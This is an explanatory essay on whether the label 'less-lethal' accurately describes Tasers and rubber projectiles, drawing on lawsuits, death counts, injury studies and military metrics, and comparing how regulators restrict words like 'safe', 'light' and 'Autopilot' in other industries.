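By 2013 the company was warning in bold type that a Taser could, in rare cases, take over the heart's rhythm and lead to cardiac arrest. It advised officers to keep total exposure below about 15 seconds and to avoid shocking people who were elderly, frail, exhausted, agitated or possibly on drugs. Officers can act on these warnings, which makes them far more useful than "minimizing the risk", but they also grew to about 4,500 words. Tiffany Bratton, one of three Virginia officers accused of ignoring them before a man's death in 2013, testified that she "would not Tase anyone" if she obeyed every warning.

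### What juries decided

The company first lost in court in June 2008. Police in Salinas, California, had shocked Robert Heston 25 times in 74 seconds, and he died. A federal jury found that the company should have known that prolonged shocks could cause cardiac arrest and had failed to warn the police, as the Daily Journal reports. The jurors assigned 15% of the responsibility to the company and 85% to Heston, who had taken methamphetamine. They awarded about $1 million in compensation and $5.2 million in punitive damages.

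The courts threw out most of the jury's award. The trial judge struck out the punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Heston v. TASER International* (2011). It noted that Taser had made some effort to warn its customers, though not enough, and that the jury did not think Taser actually knew of the risk. Reuters puts the final award at $150,000. Taser said new research had disproved the plaintiffs' theory that the shocks had made Heston's blood dangerously acidic, but the human studies it relied on mostly tested shocks of no more than 15 seconds.

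The second case is more damaging, because the company had the relevant studies. In March 2008, a police officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, confronted Darryl Turner, a 17-year-old who had just lost his job at a supermarket and was refusing to leave. The officer aimed at Turner's chest, as he had been trained to do, and held the trigger down until Turner collapsed 37 seconds later. Turner died of cardiac arrest. A jury awarded his family $10 million for the company's failure to warn, and the trial judge cut the award to about $5.5 million. In *Fontenot v. TASER International* (2013), two of the three judges on the Fourth Circuit panel upheld the finding of negligence but ordered a new trial on the amount. Reutter's *Liability against Taser for Negligence Upheld but $5.5 Million Damages Award Reversed* reports that the parties then settled confidentially.

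Turner died more than two years after the Arizona agreement. Even if the officer had read the new marketing sentences closely, he would not have learned from them to aim lower.

The company won far more often than it lost. A jury rejected Powers's claim over his fractured vertebra, and the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Powers v. Taser International* (2007). In *Rosa v. TASER Int'l, Inc* (Justia, 2012), a suit over a death, judges ruled for the company without a trial. In May 2007 the company announced that it had faced 45 death and injury suits without a loss. But Bloomberg News found that it had settled at least ten suits that it had reported as wins, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

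The chest warning shifted legal costs from the company to local governments. From 2004 to 2009, plaintiffs named the company in more than 40% of their wrongful death suits against local governments over Taser incidents. After the warning, they named it in about 20%. The company told investors in 2015 that its new approach to warnings and other legal risks had been "highly effective" in protecting itself and its customers. Suits against local governments did fall, from at least 44 in 2009 to at least 31 in 2016, but cities more often had to defend them alone.

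In July 2011, almost two years after the company changed its advice, another officer from the same Charlotte police department shot La-Reko Williams in the chest with a Taser, and Williams died. This time the family's lawyer dropped the company from the suit because it had issued a warning. The city lost and paid $706,479. When the lawyer asked the officer whether his department had ever told him to avoid the chest, he answered, "I don't believe so." The company's spokesman, Steve Tuttle, asked, "What more can we do?" and told Reuters that the company sends its warnings to departments and trainers and posts them online.

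### "Saving Lives Every Day"

The company's broader defence is that Tasers save lives, and it used "Saving Lives Every Day" as a slogan. It also kept using the word "safe". *Warnings and Risks* (Tuttle, 2010), from a media kit, recommended "Safe, effective and accountable" as a crisis message, on slides with figures from 2007.

Whether a Taser saves a life depends on what the officer would have done without it. If the alternative was a gun, the company is very probably right that the Taser saves lives. Schlosberg argued that most Taser shocks replace batons, pepper spray or physical holds, which rarely kill. But a 2011 National Institute of Justice report, cited by Reuters, found that Tasers, when used appropriately, have a margin of safety at least as great as most alternatives.

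## Did "less-lethal" describe the risk accurately or change how the weapons were used?

A Taser is almost certainly less deadly than a gun. But nobody knows how often American police kill someone with a Taser, a baton or a rubber bullet, because nobody counts how often police use these weapons. It is also unclear whether the term "less-lethal" changed how police used them, since police forces were buying many more of them while they were adopting the term.

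### What journalists and doctors have counted

The Associated Press count began after George Floyd died under a Minneapolis police officer's knee in 2020. A team of journalists led by the agency spent three years looking for people who had died after police used force other than guns, and documented 1,036 deaths from 2012 to 2021. As *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* (Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering, 2024) explains, the team filed about 7,000 records requests and accepted a case only when it had primary documents, usually from a government agency. It left out shootings, car crashes after police chases and most deaths in jail.

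The true number is higher. The journalists suspected about 100 further deaths that they could not confirm, and some states restrict access to records. They could document only one death in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, a city of 1.6 million people, the same number as in Philadelphia, Mississippi, which has a population of 7,000.

The figure also includes deaths after police used force without weapons. Police had most often used a Taser or held the person face down. Punches and takedowns were also common, while pepper spray and bean bag rounds were rarer. So anyone who cites "over 1,000 deaths" as evidence against less-lethal weapons is counting people like Floyd, who died under an officer's body weight.

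Reuters counted only deaths after Taser use, going back to 1983. Reuters (2017) first published a total of 1,005, and Reid, Eisler and Smith (2019) raised it to 1,081. The reporters included a death only if they could name the victim and confirm that police had used a Taser, and with a few exceptions they left out people whom police also shot. The Congressional Research Service dates the 1,081 deaths from 1983 to 2017, but Reuters' *Black Americans disproportionately die in police Taser confrontations* extends the period to the end of 2018. The Reuters and Associated Press totals overlap for seven years, so adding them together would be a mistake.

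The main source on rubber and plastic bullets is a review of the medical literature by Haar and colleagues (2017), which also covers bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. They screened 3,228 articles and selected 26, published between 1990 and 2017. These described 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 suffered permanent disabilities.

Across the 26 studies, 2.7% of people died and 15% were permanently disabled. These figures are not the odds for someone hit by a rubber bullet, because people with only bruises seldom appear in medical studies. One of the studies was a forensic series of 17 people, all of whom had died. Without it, the share of deaths falls to 1.8%. Another study described 154 people with eye injuries, all permanently disabled, who accounted for more than half of the disabilities in the review. By contrast, one study of 612 people recorded a single death. Haar and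 colleagues judged the studies too different to pool and write that their findings do not allow a precise estimate of how common deaths and injuries are.

The review gives better evidence on where a hit does the most damage. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only seven of 738 injuries to arms and legs caused permanent disability. About half of the deaths followed hits to the head or neck. A round that police call "less-lethal" can therefore be fairly mild or very dangerous, depending on where it lands.

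Haar also led an update, Lethal in Disguise's *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), which added 19 studies published from 2016 to 2021. These covered 2,190 injured people, of whom 12 died and 945 suffered permanent injuries. The share who died was 0.5%, down from 2.7% in the first review, while the share with permanent injuries was 43%, up from 15%. About three-quarters of the people in the update were injured by metal birdshot that police fired in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Birdshot often blinds people, and the first review had largely left it out, so these changes don't show that rubber bullets had become less deadly but more disabling.

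Police in Kashmir also stretched the term "less-lethal" to cover birdshot, which is ordinary hunting ammunition, when they fired it from more than 50 metres. A birdshot pellet leaves the gun with about 8 joules, far below the 90 foot-pounds (about 120 joules) above which severe damage becomes very likely under an old US Army guideline. But the Army derived that guideline from tests with rubber balls about an inch across, and a pellet is only about 3 millimetres wide. Per square millimetre, the pellet carries about five times as much energy as one of those balls would at the 120-joule limit, so it can pierce an eye that the ball might only bruise.

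### Deaths after force and deaths from force

Many of the people in these counts would have been in danger anyway. Someone who has taken a large dose of methamphetamine may fight with police, receive two shocks, spend several minutes face down under two officers, and die. This person died after police used a Taser, but a medical examiner may not be able to determine whether the Taser killed them.

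Reuters obtained official cause-of-death rulings for 712 of the first 1,005 deaths it counted. Of those rulings, 153 listed the Taser as a cause or contributing factor. Most of the others attributed the death to some combination of drugs, heart trouble, other medical conditions and physical injuries. The manufacturer acknowledged only 24 Taser deaths, all from secondary injuries such as falls or fires. So in 2017 someone could have cited a respectable source for 1,005, 153 or 24 Taser deaths.

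The middle figure is the most useful of the three, but it could be too high or too low. Reuters had no ruling for 293 deaths. Many of the rulings it did have listed several causes and did not settle whether the person would have lived without the shock. Steve Tuttle, the company's spokesman, told Reuters that medical examiners may not understand how the weapon affects the body and may be "over-listing" possible factors.

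But examiners can also overlook force. Medical officials said that police had caused or contributed to about half of the deaths in the Associated Press investigation. In many other cases, officials blamed drugs or existing health problems and did not mention significant force by police (Dunklin, 2024, *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force*).

A shock can be the cause of death even when the person was already ill. The Congressional Research Service notes that 245 of the people in the Reuters count had a heart condition, and that 273 showed signs of mental illness, emotional distress or a neurological disorder. If a man with a weak heart would have lived without the shock, the shock caused his death, and his heart explains why he died when most people survive. Police regularly meet people in poor health, so a realistic estimate of the risk has to include them.

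### Why the counts give no rate

The death rate from Tasers is the number of deaths they caused divided by the number of times police used them, but Reid and colleagues report that no government agency tracks the number of uses. The FBI collects data on police use of force, but it will not publish details of incidents until 80% of agencies take part, and 72% were taking part in September 2024. Researchers often have to rely on news stories instead, and journalists rarely cover an arrest in which someone is shocked and recovers.

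At least 32% of the people in the Reuters count were black, compared with 14% of the US population. This could mean that police use Tasers on black people more often, that the shocks are more likely to kill them, or both. The explanation matters for preventing deaths, but no one can identify it without knowing how often police used Tasers on each group.

It is still safe to say that Tasers are less lethal than rifles, but that is a very modest claim. Suppose that Tasers caused all 1,081 deaths, which is surely far too many. For them to be as deadly as a rifle that kills 20% of the people it wounds, police could have used them only about 5,400 times. More than 4,300 agencies already had Tasers by the end of 2003, so that would be little more than one use per agency in the weapon's whole history. The true number is certainly much larger.

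### Less lethal than a gun, but often not a substitute for one

The comparison with a gun matters most when an officer would otherwise have fired one, which is often not the case. In October 2018 sheriff's deputies in San Mateo County, California, used a Taser on Chinedu Okobi, who was unarmed, and he died. They blamed the confrontation on his refusal to stop walking in traffic. Hardly anyone would argue that this would have justified shooting him, so the fact that a Taser is less lethal than a pistol is a weak defence of using it. The more relevant alternatives were to talk to him for longer, wait for help or take hold of him.

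Okobi's case was not unusual. Reid and colleagues found that about 90% of the people who died after Taser shocks in 2018 were unarmed. An unarmed person can still be dangerous, but Dunklin reports that the person was hurting others or posed a danger in only about 30% of the Associated Press cases. In another 25%, the person was not threatening anyone or had committed a minor infraction at most. The rest were non-violent situations in which police said the person was resisting arrest or trying to flee.

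These are shares of deaths, not all uses, so they do not show how often police use the weapons on people who pose no threat. But they do show that many of the deaths happened where using a gun would have been hard to justify. Some observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service argue that the weapons are better described as "force multipliers" than as alternatives to lethal force.

A weapon can be far less deadly than a gun and still increase the number of people police kill. To use invented figures, suppose police in a large city shoot 100 people a year and 40 of them die. The city then buys a new weapon that kills one in every 200 people it is used on. Officers use it 6,000 times a year, including 20 times when they would otherwise have fired a gun.

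| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People shot | 100 | 80 |
| Deaths from shooting (40%) | 40 | 32 |
| Uses of the new weapon | 0 | 6,000 |
| Deaths from the new weapon (0.5%) | 0 | 30 |
| Total deaths | 40 | 62 |

A shooting has a 40% chance of killing someone and a use of the new weapon has a 0.5% chance, so each use is 80 times less likely to kill. Total deaths rise if officers use the weapon more than 80 times for every shooting they avoid. Here they use it 300 times, and 22 more people die each year. The city could still truthfully advertise the weapon as less lethal than a firearm.

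The result depends heavily on the death rate. If the weapon killed one person in 10,000 instead of one in 200, the 6,000 uses would cause an average of 0.6 deaths a year, and total deaths would fall from 40 to about 33. The result also depends on what officers did before they had the weapon. In the other 5,980 cases, they might have used batons or physical holds, which sometimes kill too. If those methods killed one person in 1,000, the new weapon would also prevent about six deaths, and the increase in deaths would be 16 instead of 22. To know whether a real weapon saves lives, a city would need data on at least how often the weapon kills, how often officers use it, and what they would have done without it. American police mostly do not have this data.

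### Attempts to put a number on the label

Lethal in Disguise says that nobody has yet drawn an objective line between lethal weapons and less-lethal or non-lethal ones. The US military did try to draw one. Slides by Kenny (2000) list creating "a quantitative definition of non-lethal weapons" among the tasks of the Human Effects Advisory Panel.

The panel proposed four thresholds. In a group of 1,000 people, the weapon should incapacitate at least 980, leave no more than ten unaffected, permanently injure no more than five and kill no more than five. At most 20 people could then keep fighting, but Heal observed that some people fought on after scores of hits, which suggests that many projectiles would not meet this standard.

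A harder blow will stop more people, but it will also injure more of them. Because people vary in size, age and health, a weapon strong enough to stop nearly everyone may be too strong for the frailest.

The limit on deaths alone is not very demanding. Even if the Taser had caused all 1,081 deaths in the Reuters count, it would meet the limit as long as police had used it at least 216,200 times. That is about 50 uses over many years for each agency that had Tasers by 2003, and the actual number of uses is probably well above that. The invented weapon in the example above exactly meets the panel's limit, yet it adds 22 deaths a year. A limit on deaths per use cannot limit total deaths unless someone also limits the number of uses.

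Robin Coupland, the surgeon whom the Congressional Research Service quotes on military rifles, raised a more basic objection in 1997, apparently not in response to the panel. He asked whether rifles that kill only 20–25% of the people they wound should count as less-lethal too. The panel's thresholds are a fairly good answer, because a 20% death rate among the wounded is 40 times the 0.5% limit. The objection is harder to answer if a definition includes no numbers and so has to rely on what the designers intended.

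The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Coupland's is a percentage of the people wounded, while the panel's is a percentage of everyone the weapon is used against. If soldiers hit only one in every 50 people they fire at, and a quarter of those hit die, the rifle kills 0.5% of the people it is used against, which is within the panel's limit on deaths. It fails the panel's standard only because it leaves far more than 1% of them unaffected. The requirement that the weapon work therefore also stops a deadly weapon from qualifying merely because it usually misses.

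The Pentagon's current rules set no maximum death rate, but the Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012) requires developers to estimate each weapon's "risk of significant injury". This is the chance that the weapon directly causes a death, a permanent injury, or an injury at level 1 or above on a scale of the care needed. At level 0, the injured person or a comrade can treat the injury. Level 1 covers emergency care from a first responder, including resuscitation, and level 2 covers hospital care such as surgery.

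Suppose a hypothetical weapon hits 1,000 people. Of these, 950 need first aid at most, 40 need a paramedic, eight need surgery and two die. The risk of significant injury is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. A second hypothetical weapon that sends 50 people to a paramedic and kills nobody would also score 5%. The measure helps a commander plan for casualties, but it is a poor basis for calling a weapon non-lethal because it combines deaths with injuries that a paramedic can treat. The word "directly" could also lead an analyst to leave out some indirect deaths. The 24 deaths that Taser's maker accepted all came from secondary injuries such as falls and fires.

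The officials who write the requirements for each Department of Defense weapon choose its acceptable level of risk, or "tolerable" risk in safety engineering, with advice from troops who might use it. The department does not set one level for all weapons. The department's instruction does not give the civilians who might be hit any say in the decision.

The second measure, the "human effects readiness level", describes how good the evidence is.

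| Level | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed on paper how the weapon affects the body |
| 2 | Studied the proposed effect in cells |
| 3 | Identified the effect clearly, and planned or begun tests on small animals |
| 4 | Won scientific acceptance for the effect, and measured in small animals how it grows with the dose |
| 5 | Studied effects, effectiveness and safety in large animals |
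| 6 | Confirmed safety in primates or other large animals, as a basis for limited tests on people |
| 7 | Tested a prototype on people or surrogates under tightly controlled conditions |
| 8 | Tested a mature prototype on people or surrogates under realistic conditions in the field |
| 9 | Included people or surrogates in operational tests, and checked the data against live fire and real use |

The scale mostly measures how much researchers know about a weapon, not how safe it is, although level 6 assumes that the animal tests went well. It is most useful alongside the estimated risk of significant injury. An estimate of 1% deserves some trust if it is based on years of use in the field, but is little more than a guess if it is based on cell studies. Few public claims about these weapons indicate how strong the evidence behind them is.

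But the Department of Defense does not require a weapon to reach a particular level. It does require an assessment of the effects on people during development, and an independent board of medical and safety officials reviews the evidence. The board can recommend more research, but its role is advisory, according to the instruction. A high level can also be falsely reassuring if the tests did not resemble the situations in which people die. Most of the human studies that Taser relied on tested shocks of no more than 15 seconds, while Darryl Turner's shock lasted 37 seconds.

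### Did the new word change anyone's behaviour?

None of the research described here compared the effects of the two labels on police officers, jurors or the public. The closest is an experiment by Mourtgos, Adams and Baty (2021), in *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy*. They asked a nationally representative sample about different types of police force and found that people do not rank them along a single scale, although police policies usually do. The public may therefore learn little from the "less" in "less-lethal", which places a weapon below a gun on such a scale. This is speculation, because the experiment varied the type of force and not its name.

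The evidence does not show whether the term "less-lethal" had any effect, such as making officers more careful or helping police departments in court, as the departments had hoped. The history of police forces that changed their vocabulary cannot settle the question, because their weapons, training and legal advice changed too. A researcher could learn more by giving mock jurors the same account of a death, with "non-lethal" in half the copies and "less-lethal" in the other half.

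Labels could affect how weapons are used. The Congressional Research Service reports a concern that agencies might adopt looser rules for weapons with a special "less-than-lethal" status, because they seem unlikely to kill. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (2024), a review by eye specialists, similarly warns that underreporting of the risks may contribute to "prolonged and increasingly liberal use". Both concerns are plausible, but they apply to "less-lethal" almost as much as to "non-lethal", because an officer who hears only that a weapon is less deadly than a gun still hasn't learned to avoid the chest or the eyes.

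The term "non-lethal" has not disappeared either. *Verification and optimization of impact-response consistency in human thoracic targets*, a 2026 engineering paper, defines "non-lethal" projectiles as weapons that incapacitate people temporarily "without causing permanent injury". A few sentences later, it describes two people who died in China in 2008 after police shot them in the chest with rubber projectiles. The researchers evidently knew about the danger and used the term anyway. This supports Heal's view that the term doesn't mislead specialists, but is only weak evidence about whether it misleads other people.

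### Fewer shootings or more force?

Even critics of the weapons accept that they can save lives. The Omega Research Foundation's *My Eye Exploded* (2024) condemns rounds that scatter many projectiles, but accepts that accurate single projectiles can prevent deaths and injuries when police use them lawfully in place of a gun. Taser's maker told Reuters that its devices had saved tens of thousands of lives. LeVine, an official in the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons programme, writes, citing a battalion commander, that such weapons saved civilian lives in Iraq.

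This is plausible when the alternative was a gun, but a total for lives saved depends on an estimate of how many encounters would otherwise have ended in a death, and the company has an interest in a large number. One commander's opinion is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't measure how many lives were saved.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that easy access to the weapons can lead to more force. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017 study of three police departments in which officers under the least restrictive policy were more likely to use force. It also cites a finding by the National Institute of Justice that some officers turn to a stun gun too early, when they could have talked to the person or used their hands. Three departments is a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how much violent crime their officers faced. The study also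 did not examine whether the stricter policies led to fewer injuries, which matters because more frequent force could be acceptable if it were much milder.

Some police officers worry about the opposite problem. In Police Magazine's *Less-Lethal*, Todd Keister, a state police lieutenant, agrees that pepper spray and Tasers have reduced injuries to both officers and suspects. But he fears that attackers will become bolder if they expect a bean bag instead of a bullet, and that officers will hesitate when they need to shoot. He acknowledges that no research has tested whether attackers think this way. He also says the weapons have led the public to expect police never to hurt anyone. If he is right, replacing "non-lethal" with "less-lethal" did not end the belief that made the old term misleading.

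A police department could learn more by issuing the weapons on randomly chosen shifts and recording every use of force on all shifts, not just uses of the new weapons. If the shifts with the weapons had fewer shootings and the same amount of other force, the weapons would be replacing guns. If they had the same number of shootings but more total force, officers would be using the weapons on people they would otherwise have handled more gently.

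## What have other industries done with the words "safe" and "harmless"?

International standards bodies have advised against the adjective "safe" since at least 1990, because the public tends to misread it. Clause 4 of ISO/IEC Guide 51 recommends naming the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and "safe" flooring becomes "slip resistant".

The flooring example is the better of the two. "Safe" flooring might mean that it doesn't burn, doesn't give off fumes or doesn't trip people. "Slip resistant" names one hazard, so a buyer worried about fire knows to ask about it, and "resistant" implies that people may still slip. "Protective helmet" is less of an improvement because it doesn't specify what the helmet protects against or how well.

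ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), the first edition of the guide, gave much the same advice, though without the flooring example. It described the adjective as "not incorrect" but unhelpful, and added that even at the highest level of safety a product "can only be relatively safe". ISO/IEC have not fully followed their own advice. The 2014 edition defines "inherently safe design" as measures that eliminate hazards or reduce risks, so a design that only reduces a risk can count as inherently safe.

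Guide 51 is advice to people who draft standards. For some products, regulators have gone further and made the words unlawful.

### Pesticides

A US federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Labeling Requirements for Pesticides and Devices*, prohibits pesticide labels from describing the product as "safe", "harmless", "nonpoisonous", "noninjurious" or "nontoxic to humans and pets". A product whose label uses any of these terms is misbranded. The rule dates from 1975 and has been amended many times.

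The rule applies to these words even if sellers add "when used as directed". The National Institute of Justice uses a very similar condition, "when used as designed and intended", to define less-lethal weapons. Such a condition offers little protection if people often ignore the directions, and a shopper may well remember "safe" and forget the rest.

The rule also treats "non-numerical and/or comparative statements" about safety, such as "Among the least toxic chemicals known", as misbranding. A company that replaced "non-toxic" with "less toxic", as police replaced "non-lethal" with "less-lethal", would probably still be breaking the law.

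Sellers must instead print a warning whose strength depends on test results. The table gives the categories for swallowing, which are based on the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of the test animals.

| Category | Dose that kills half the animals | Signal word | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 50 mg/kg | DANGER, with "Poison" in red and a skull and crossbones | "Fatal if swallowed" |
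| II | Over 50, up to 500 mg/kg | WARNING | "May be fatal if swallowed" |
| III | Over 500, up to 5,000 mg/kg | CAUTION | "Harmful if swallowed" |
| IV | Over 5,000 mg/kg | None required | None required |

There are similar scales for absorption through the skin, inhalation, eye irritation and skin irritation, and the worst of the five results determines the signal word.

Even in category IV, the seller may not call the product safe, and the label must normally include "Keep Out of Reach of Children". A product can enter category IV with a lethal dose just above 5,000 mg/kg. For a 10-kilogram toddler, that is about 50 grams, if children are as sensitive as the test animals.

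Sellers also can't use a stronger signal word than the tests justify unless the regulator agrees. Without this restriction, a cautious company could print DANGER on everything to protect itself from lawsuits, and shoppers would no longer learn anything from the word. Taser's maker had no such limit on its warnings, which grew to about 4,500 words.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the rule, also considers what buyers may infer from a true statement. EPA's *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers* says that advertising an insect repellent as "DEET free" may count as misbranding, because buyers might conclude that a product without DEET, a common active ingredient, is safe, or safer than one with it. Anyone who wants to avoid DEET can check the list of active ingredients on the front of the label.

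The EPA's restrictions on the word "safe" may not cover companies that apply pesticides without selling them. Someone asked the agency about a lawn care company that had used the word in a newspaper advertisement for mosquito control. The agency replied that sellers generally cannot use it to advertise a pesticide. But a company that only sprays its customers' lawns, and leaves no pesticide with them, is not legally selling a pesticide. The EPA may therefore have to leave the advertisement to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in general.

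### Chemicals and disinfectants in Europe

The European Union has a similar rule for chemicals. Under its regulation on classification and labelling, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Article 25*, suppliers may not print "non-toxic", "non-harmful", "non-polluting", "ecological" or any other statement on a label that suggests the product isn't hazardous or that conflicts with its official classification. They may add information if it gives further detail and doesn't cast doubt on the required warnings. Presumably, a supplier of drain cleaner could therefore explain which gloves to wear but couldn't describe the product as gentle.

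Such words are restricted because they might mislead users about a chemical's hazards or understate them, according to HSENI's *Labelling and packaging*, guidance from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator. *Terms to avoid on a hazard label*, from its British counterpart, HSE, adds "safe" to the list and warns companies about product names. The warning about names is sensible, because a name that includes "eco" repeats the claim every time someone reads or says it. In 2024 EU lawmakers extended the restriction to advertisements for hazardous chemicals, in an amendment published by the Council of the European Union. These advertisements must also include the hazard warnings.

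A separate EU law, *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012*, covers biocidal products, such as disinfectants and insect repellents. It bars advertisers from using "harmless", "non-toxic", "natural" or even "low-risk biocidal product". The list ends with "or any similar indication", and the outcome of a German court case depended on those four words.

The drugstore chain dm sold a disinfectant called BioLYTHE with "skin friendly" on the label. A German association that campaigns against unfair competition objected, although "skin friendly" is not on the EU's list of banned phrases for such products. In June 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that the phrase was also unlawful (*Advertising for biocidal products*, 2024).

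Without the open-ended wording, companies could replace each banned word with the nearest permitted one. But the wording also leaves companies unsure which phrases a court will consider similar, and it bans some phrases that might have helped people. Disinfectants probably differ in how much they irritate skin, and a nurse with eczema who disinfects her hands 50 times a day would like to know which is mildest. She would learn more from the share of users who developed a rash than from "skin friendly", but a company that is barred from using the phrase has no obvious duty to publish the figure instead.

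### Medicines

Drug companies have set themselves a looser limit. The *Code of Practice* (2019) of their trade body, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations, bars them from calling a medicine "safe" without proper qualification or claiming that it has no side effects, toxic hazards or risk of addiction. So a company cannot promote a painkiller to doctors simply as "safe", but it could write that 3% of the 2,000 adults in a trial stopped taking it because of side effects (invented figures).

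Here a qualification can make the claim acceptable, but not on an American pesticide. This may be because doctors have training and detailed prescribing information, while anyone can buy insect spray. With medicines, unlike pesticides, the person who bears the risk also usually gets the benefit. Side effects that would be intolerable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a treatment for leukaemia, so "safe" means little until the company specifies for whom and for what. The drug industry also wrote its own code, which may explain the difference more cynically, but I would expect even an independent regulator to allow qualified claims to doctors.

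### Sunscreen

American sunscreen makers may no longer use "waterproof", "sweatproof" or "sunblock". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the words in *Labeling and Effectiveness Testing; Sunscreen Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (2011), a rule for sunscreens that companies sell without individual FDA approval. The agency called them "exaggerations of performance" and did not think anyone could substantiate them.

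The FDA treated the sunscreen claims "instant protection" and "all-day" protection differently, because they might be true of some product. A company may use them if it submits adequate data and the FDA approves. The FDA had already received test results meant to show that several sunscreens protect immediately, but the testers appeared to have waited 15 minutes after applying the sunscreen before switching on the lamp.

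Instead of calling a sunscreen "waterproof", a company can claim that it is water resistant for 40 or 80 minutes, depending on its test results. Testers apply the sunscreen to at least ten volunteers, who spend 20-minute periods in water with 15 minutes of drying. On the label, the company must direct buyers to reapply the sunscreen after 40 or 80 minutes of swimming or sweating, immediately after towelling, and at least every two hours.

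This is the clearest example here of a measured claim replacing an absolute one. A parent at a pool can act on "40 minutes" by looking at a clock. But the claim depends on the test conditions, and it is easy to miss that testers apply two milligrams of sunscreen to each square centimetre of skin. Some people asked the FDA to put a specific amount in the directions, such as two tablespoons, so that buyers would use more. The FDA refused because the right amount depends on the product and how much skin a person wants to cover, so the directions call only for applying it "liberally" or "generously".

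The FDA also considered how sunscreen might change behaviour. It lets companies claim a lower risk of skin cancer only for sunscreens that meet a minimum standard, and only when used "with other sun protection measures", such as spending less time in the sun. It set these limits because nobody had shown that sunscreen alone reduces the risk if people respond by staying out longer. Less-lethal weapons raise the same problem, because a lower risk per use can still mean more deaths if police use them more often.

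The FDA objected to "waterproof" and similar words in 1993 and again in a 1999 rule, but it postponed that rule and then suspended it indefinitely. In 2011 it found that companies were still using the words.

### "Light" and "mild" cigarettes

A ban can remove a word from packages without changing what buyers believe. Researchers have studied this most directly with cigarettes.

Tobacco companies sold "light" and "mild" cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter. The holes let in air, which dilutes the smoke, so smoking machines recorded less tar. But smokers cover some of the holes with their fingers or lips, take bigger puffs or smoke more cigarettes, so they can take in about as much tar as they would from regular cigarettes. The "light" label was based on a real measurement, but the test conditions did not match how people smoke.

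The European Union banned the terms "light" and "mild" for cigarettes from September 2003. *What Happened to Smokers' Beliefs About Light Cigarettes When "Light/Mild" Brand Descriptors Were Banned in the UK?* (Borland and colleagues, 2008) compared surveys of smokers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Mistaken beliefs about the benefits of light cigarettes fell substantially in Britain after the ban and a public information campaign. But by 2005 the overall change was no greater than in the United States, which had no ban at the time, so the fall in Britain does not by itself show that the ban worked.

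Many tobacco companies replaced words such as "light" and "mild" with colours. *Beyond Light and Mild* (Mutti et al., 2011) surveyed smokers in the same four countries and found that about a fifth believed some brands could be less harmful than others. Smokers of gold, silver, blue or purple brands were more likely than smokers of red or black ones to think their own brand might be a little less harmful. This doesn't prove that the colours caused the belief, because people who worry about their health may choose paler packs. But it shows that smokers could still hold the belief when a brand's name made no claim about health.

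When the ban took effect in the United States in June 2010, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and the company told customers that the cigarette was staying the same and that they should ask for the gold pack. *Has the Tobacco Industry Evaded the FDA's Ban on "Light" Cigarette Descriptors?* (Connolly and Alpert, 2014) found that 92% of smokers could easily identify their usual brand after the change. Sales of the former "lights" held steady. These results are weaker evidence about belief than the surveys are, because smokers can find a brand without believing it is less harmful. But they do show that the ban did little to disrupt the product category that the old words had created.

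The cigarettes also still felt different to smoke. Yong and colleagues (2011), who followed smokers in Australia, Canada and Britain, concluded that removing the terms was not enough to eliminate the false beliefs, and pointed to the replacement names and differences in taste. A smoker who finds the smoke from a gold pack smoother has a reason to think it does less damage, whatever the pack is called.

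### "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, tested what the name suggests to drivers. The institute asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems. It told them each system's name, but not the make of car or what the system did.

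Forty-eight percent of the drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six percent thought it would be fine to take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Super Cruise was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving, so the drivers' guesses did not match what the systems could do.

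The survey isolates the effect of the name well, but most of the drivers had presumably never used these systems. People who have used them also get impressions from sources other than the name. Mueller and colleagues (2022), also at the institute, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems and found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The figure was higher for Super Cruise than for Autopilot even though its name is less suggestive. Super Cruise's hands-free design may have given drivers more confidence than any name could, but the cars may also attract different kinds of buyers.

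In July 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had told customers that they needed to supervise the car, but the department argued that such disclaimers contradicted the names and did not fix the problem. Tesla meanwhile changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". American pesticide sellers face a similar limit on disclaimers and cannot fix "harmless" by adding "when used as directed".

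In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. It ordered a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to correct its wording first. In February 2026 the department said it would not impose the suspension, because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California.

The case changed the marketing, but we can't tell from it whether drivers changed their behavior. Owners who learned to use the system as "Autopilot" may still call it that and use it the same way, just as Richard Haas still called the Taser "non-lethal" years after its maker began calling it "less-lethal".

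### When the old impression moves to the new word

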